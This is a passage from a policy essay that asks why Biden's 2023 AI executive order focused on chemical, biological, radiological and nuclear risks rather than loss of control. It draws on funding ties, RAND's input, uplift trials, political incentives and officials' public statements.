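Zwetsloot's denial is a little harder to accept in full because Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the programme valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

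Even if the critics were right about the foundation's influence, they described a push to focus on the "AI apocalypse", which is much closer to loss of control than to CBRN. On their account, loss of control should have received the most staff and deadlines, but it received the fewest. The funding may help explain why Biden's order mentioned evasion of human control at all, but it doesn't explain why that was the one danger no official had to investigate.

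The foundation's support for biosecurity is more relevant. It gave RAND nearly twice as much for biosecurity as for AI risk, and Biden emphasised the biological part of CBRN. RAND also had direct input into the text. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had sent the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the CBRN tasks. A RAND spokesperson described its role as making initial recommendations for some provisions.

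Biden's order did not fully adopt the six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress, although Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that it captured all of them. The order adopted the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, made companies report large computing clusters and had officials write rules for screening synthetic DNA. Alstott also wanted independent assessments before, during and after training, and the possibility of holding back an unsafe model, but the order required only that developers report the results of tests they had run.

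Alstott did not specify which agency should carry out any of his six recommendations. If RAND's drafts were similar, the advisers could have supplied much of the subject matter of section 4, while the White House and the departments would have added the lead agencies and consultation duties through the interagency process.

Buchanan came to the White House from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny recruited him under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed the rules strictly and had taken direction only from the president and his senior aides. These connections are weak evidence about why he or anyone else chose CBRN.

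### Early experiments and later trials

Two early demonstrations gave people something concrete to fear. In the first, published in March 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took drug-design software that normally avoids toxicity and set it to seek toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them similar to known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, so their work did not show whether a novice could produce one.

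The company ran the experiment because Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had invited it to speak about misuse at a conference. A weapons institution therefore helped start the public discussion, though the institution was Swiss and the software was not a chatbot.

In the second demonstration, from June 2023, Massachusetts Institute of Technology students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots discussed dangerous pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it did not measure uplift.

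If vivid demonstrations produced the focus on CBRN, interest should have fallen when better studies had less alarming results. Two weeks before Biden's order, RAND published preliminary work, which it announced in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). In the full results, released in January 2024, teams had planned an imaginary biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI published its own trial the same month, with 50 biologists and 50 students. Those who used GPT-4 did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

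These results do not seem to have slowed the government's work on CBRN, which continued throughout 2024. That summer, Callahan said AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. She wanted to set standards before it did, so the null results were no reason for her to stop. Her office also had a deadline to meet.

Alstott had been less cautious the previous September, when he told senators that existing models could already assist "nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". This was a weak claim, since a textbook can also assist an attack, and it is compatible with RAND's later trial. But senators could easily have heard a much stronger one. Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

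The evidence on laboratory work came much later. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of virology tasks with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, but again not by a statistically significant margin. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the trial provides little evidence about the current danger. It does suggest that governments were right to describe their early work as preparation, and that a demonstrated ability of AI to help novices make weapons cannot have prompted that work.

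### Political cost

AI rules may focus on CBRN because no lobby defends mass-casualty weapons and a company loses few customers by refusing to help make them. If so, CBRN rules should attract support from both parties, appear even where there is no weapons office, and survive a change of government better than other AI rules.

The evidence fits the first two predictions well. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* describes both parties' reaction to Amodei's hearing. American state bills also covered CBRN slightly more often than loss of control, although the states have no counter-proliferation services. In his letter, Cruz attacked section 4 as a plan to control speech and protect established companies, but he did not criticize the weapons tasks, even though they make up much of the section.

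Acting on loss of control would cost AI companies more than acting on CBRN risks. A company can stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent and still sell it for other uses, but it may have to stop training a model that it cannot show is controllable. Amodei acknowledged in 2023 that rigorous testing could slow AI development substantially and thought this might be necessary, but few of his competitors would have welcomed that message from a regulator.

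The record after 2024 is more mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for CAISI to evaluate models for CBRN and cyber risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also proposed research on AI control. By June 2026, however, the public text of his national security memorandum on AI no longer mentioned CBRN weapons. Although opposing these weapons is politically easy, so is forgetting about them when there has been no attack.

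Governments also do not always act most forcefully where restrictions are least disruptive. American officials intervened more forcefully over cyber capabilities than over CBRN, even though restrictions on hacking interfere with ordinary programming, one of the most profitable uses of AI. Lower political resistance probably made it easier to start with weapons, but it cannot explain which agencies did the work or why they finished it on time.

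### What the officials have said

The people who drafted Biden's order could settle much of this, but none of them seems to have explained publicly why they put CBRN ahead of loss of control.

Buchanan has come closest. In a 2024 interview with Washington AI Network, he described how the White House moved from its May 2023 meeting with chief executives to the July commitments and then to the order, and gave biological weapons as an example of what the AI Safety Institute's guidance would cover. Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, has since said that the administration was "very alert" to AI and biology, AlterNet reports. He did not compare this priority with others.

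Elizabeth Kelly, who became the first director of the AI Safety Institute, called herself one of the driving forces behind the order. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she argued that government should test models because national security is one of its core functions and because it has "unique expertise". She cited the defence and intelligence agencies on cyber, and Homeland Security, the health department and the Energy Department on biology. Her argument is close to the institutional explanation, but she was answering a question about why companies could not do the testing themselves, not how the drafters chose among risks.

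The US AI Safety Institute's first draft guidance, in July 2024, was about preventing deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, even though the institute's head of safety, Paul Christiano, was known for his work on loss of control. The institute could draw on other agencies' knowledge of weapons, but it had few settled methods for testing for loss of control.

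Callahan explained why her office received the CBRN task, but not why the task existed. She also revealed another motive for doing it well, which was that Congress had nearly let her office lapse while her staff were writing the report. She thought the finished work demonstrated the office's "value proposition". An office under threat has a good reason to take on a fashionable subject, whether or not it sought the assignment.

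Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, appears to have given no public account of the choice to focus on CBRN. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan names him as part of a small group that pressed for controls on AI chips in 2021 and 2022. Buchanan believed that computing power would be decisive for AI, but he says the administration justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which were reason enough for people who had never thought about highly capable AI.

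That episode shows how an established weapons category can make it easier for a new AI policy to gain support within government. Officials who would have argued for months about the future of AI could agree at once that China should not use American chips to design warheads. Gregory Allen of CSIS made a related point when he interviewed Buchanan, saying that the legal justification for a rule has to be true but need not include all the reasons for it. The CBRN tasks in Biden's order may have worked the same way for some of its drafters, though no one has said so.

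### What the weapons offices contributed

On the public evidence, companies and outside experts started the focus on CBRN, not American weapons offices. Their main concern was biology, and several of the experts had learned the subject in government. The offices contributed more to the form of the focus than to its origin. They turned a worry about pathogens into tasks covering four kinds of weapon, and assigned each task to a department with the staff to carry it out.

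They also kept the work going through 2024, when the first careful trials found little uplift and the companies' initial warnings were a year old. By then, deadlines and a threatened office's need to prove its worth probably mattered more than any new demonstration. Later closures and revoked orders show that this effect was not permanent.

If none of these offices had existed in October 2023, Biden's staff would probably still have asked for something, because they had heard enough about bioweapons. They might have asked the small White House science office that received the DNA-screening task. But they would have had no one to judge answers to nuclear questions, and a chemical and biological assessment would have taken longer than six months. The gap between CBRN and loss of control would have been smaller, but probably not zero, because companies without weapons offices also made more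 progress on the danger they knew how to measure and block.

Drafts of section 4 would be better evidence than anything the officials have said so far. The public can begin requesting records from Biden's White House in January 2030, five years after he left office, although some may stay closed longer. If RAND's drafts assigned CBRN to Homeland Security, the advisers had planned around the existing offices from the beginning. If an early draft gave loss of control its own report to the president, and a reviewer removed that report because no department would take it on, that would be the most direct support yet for the fifth premise.
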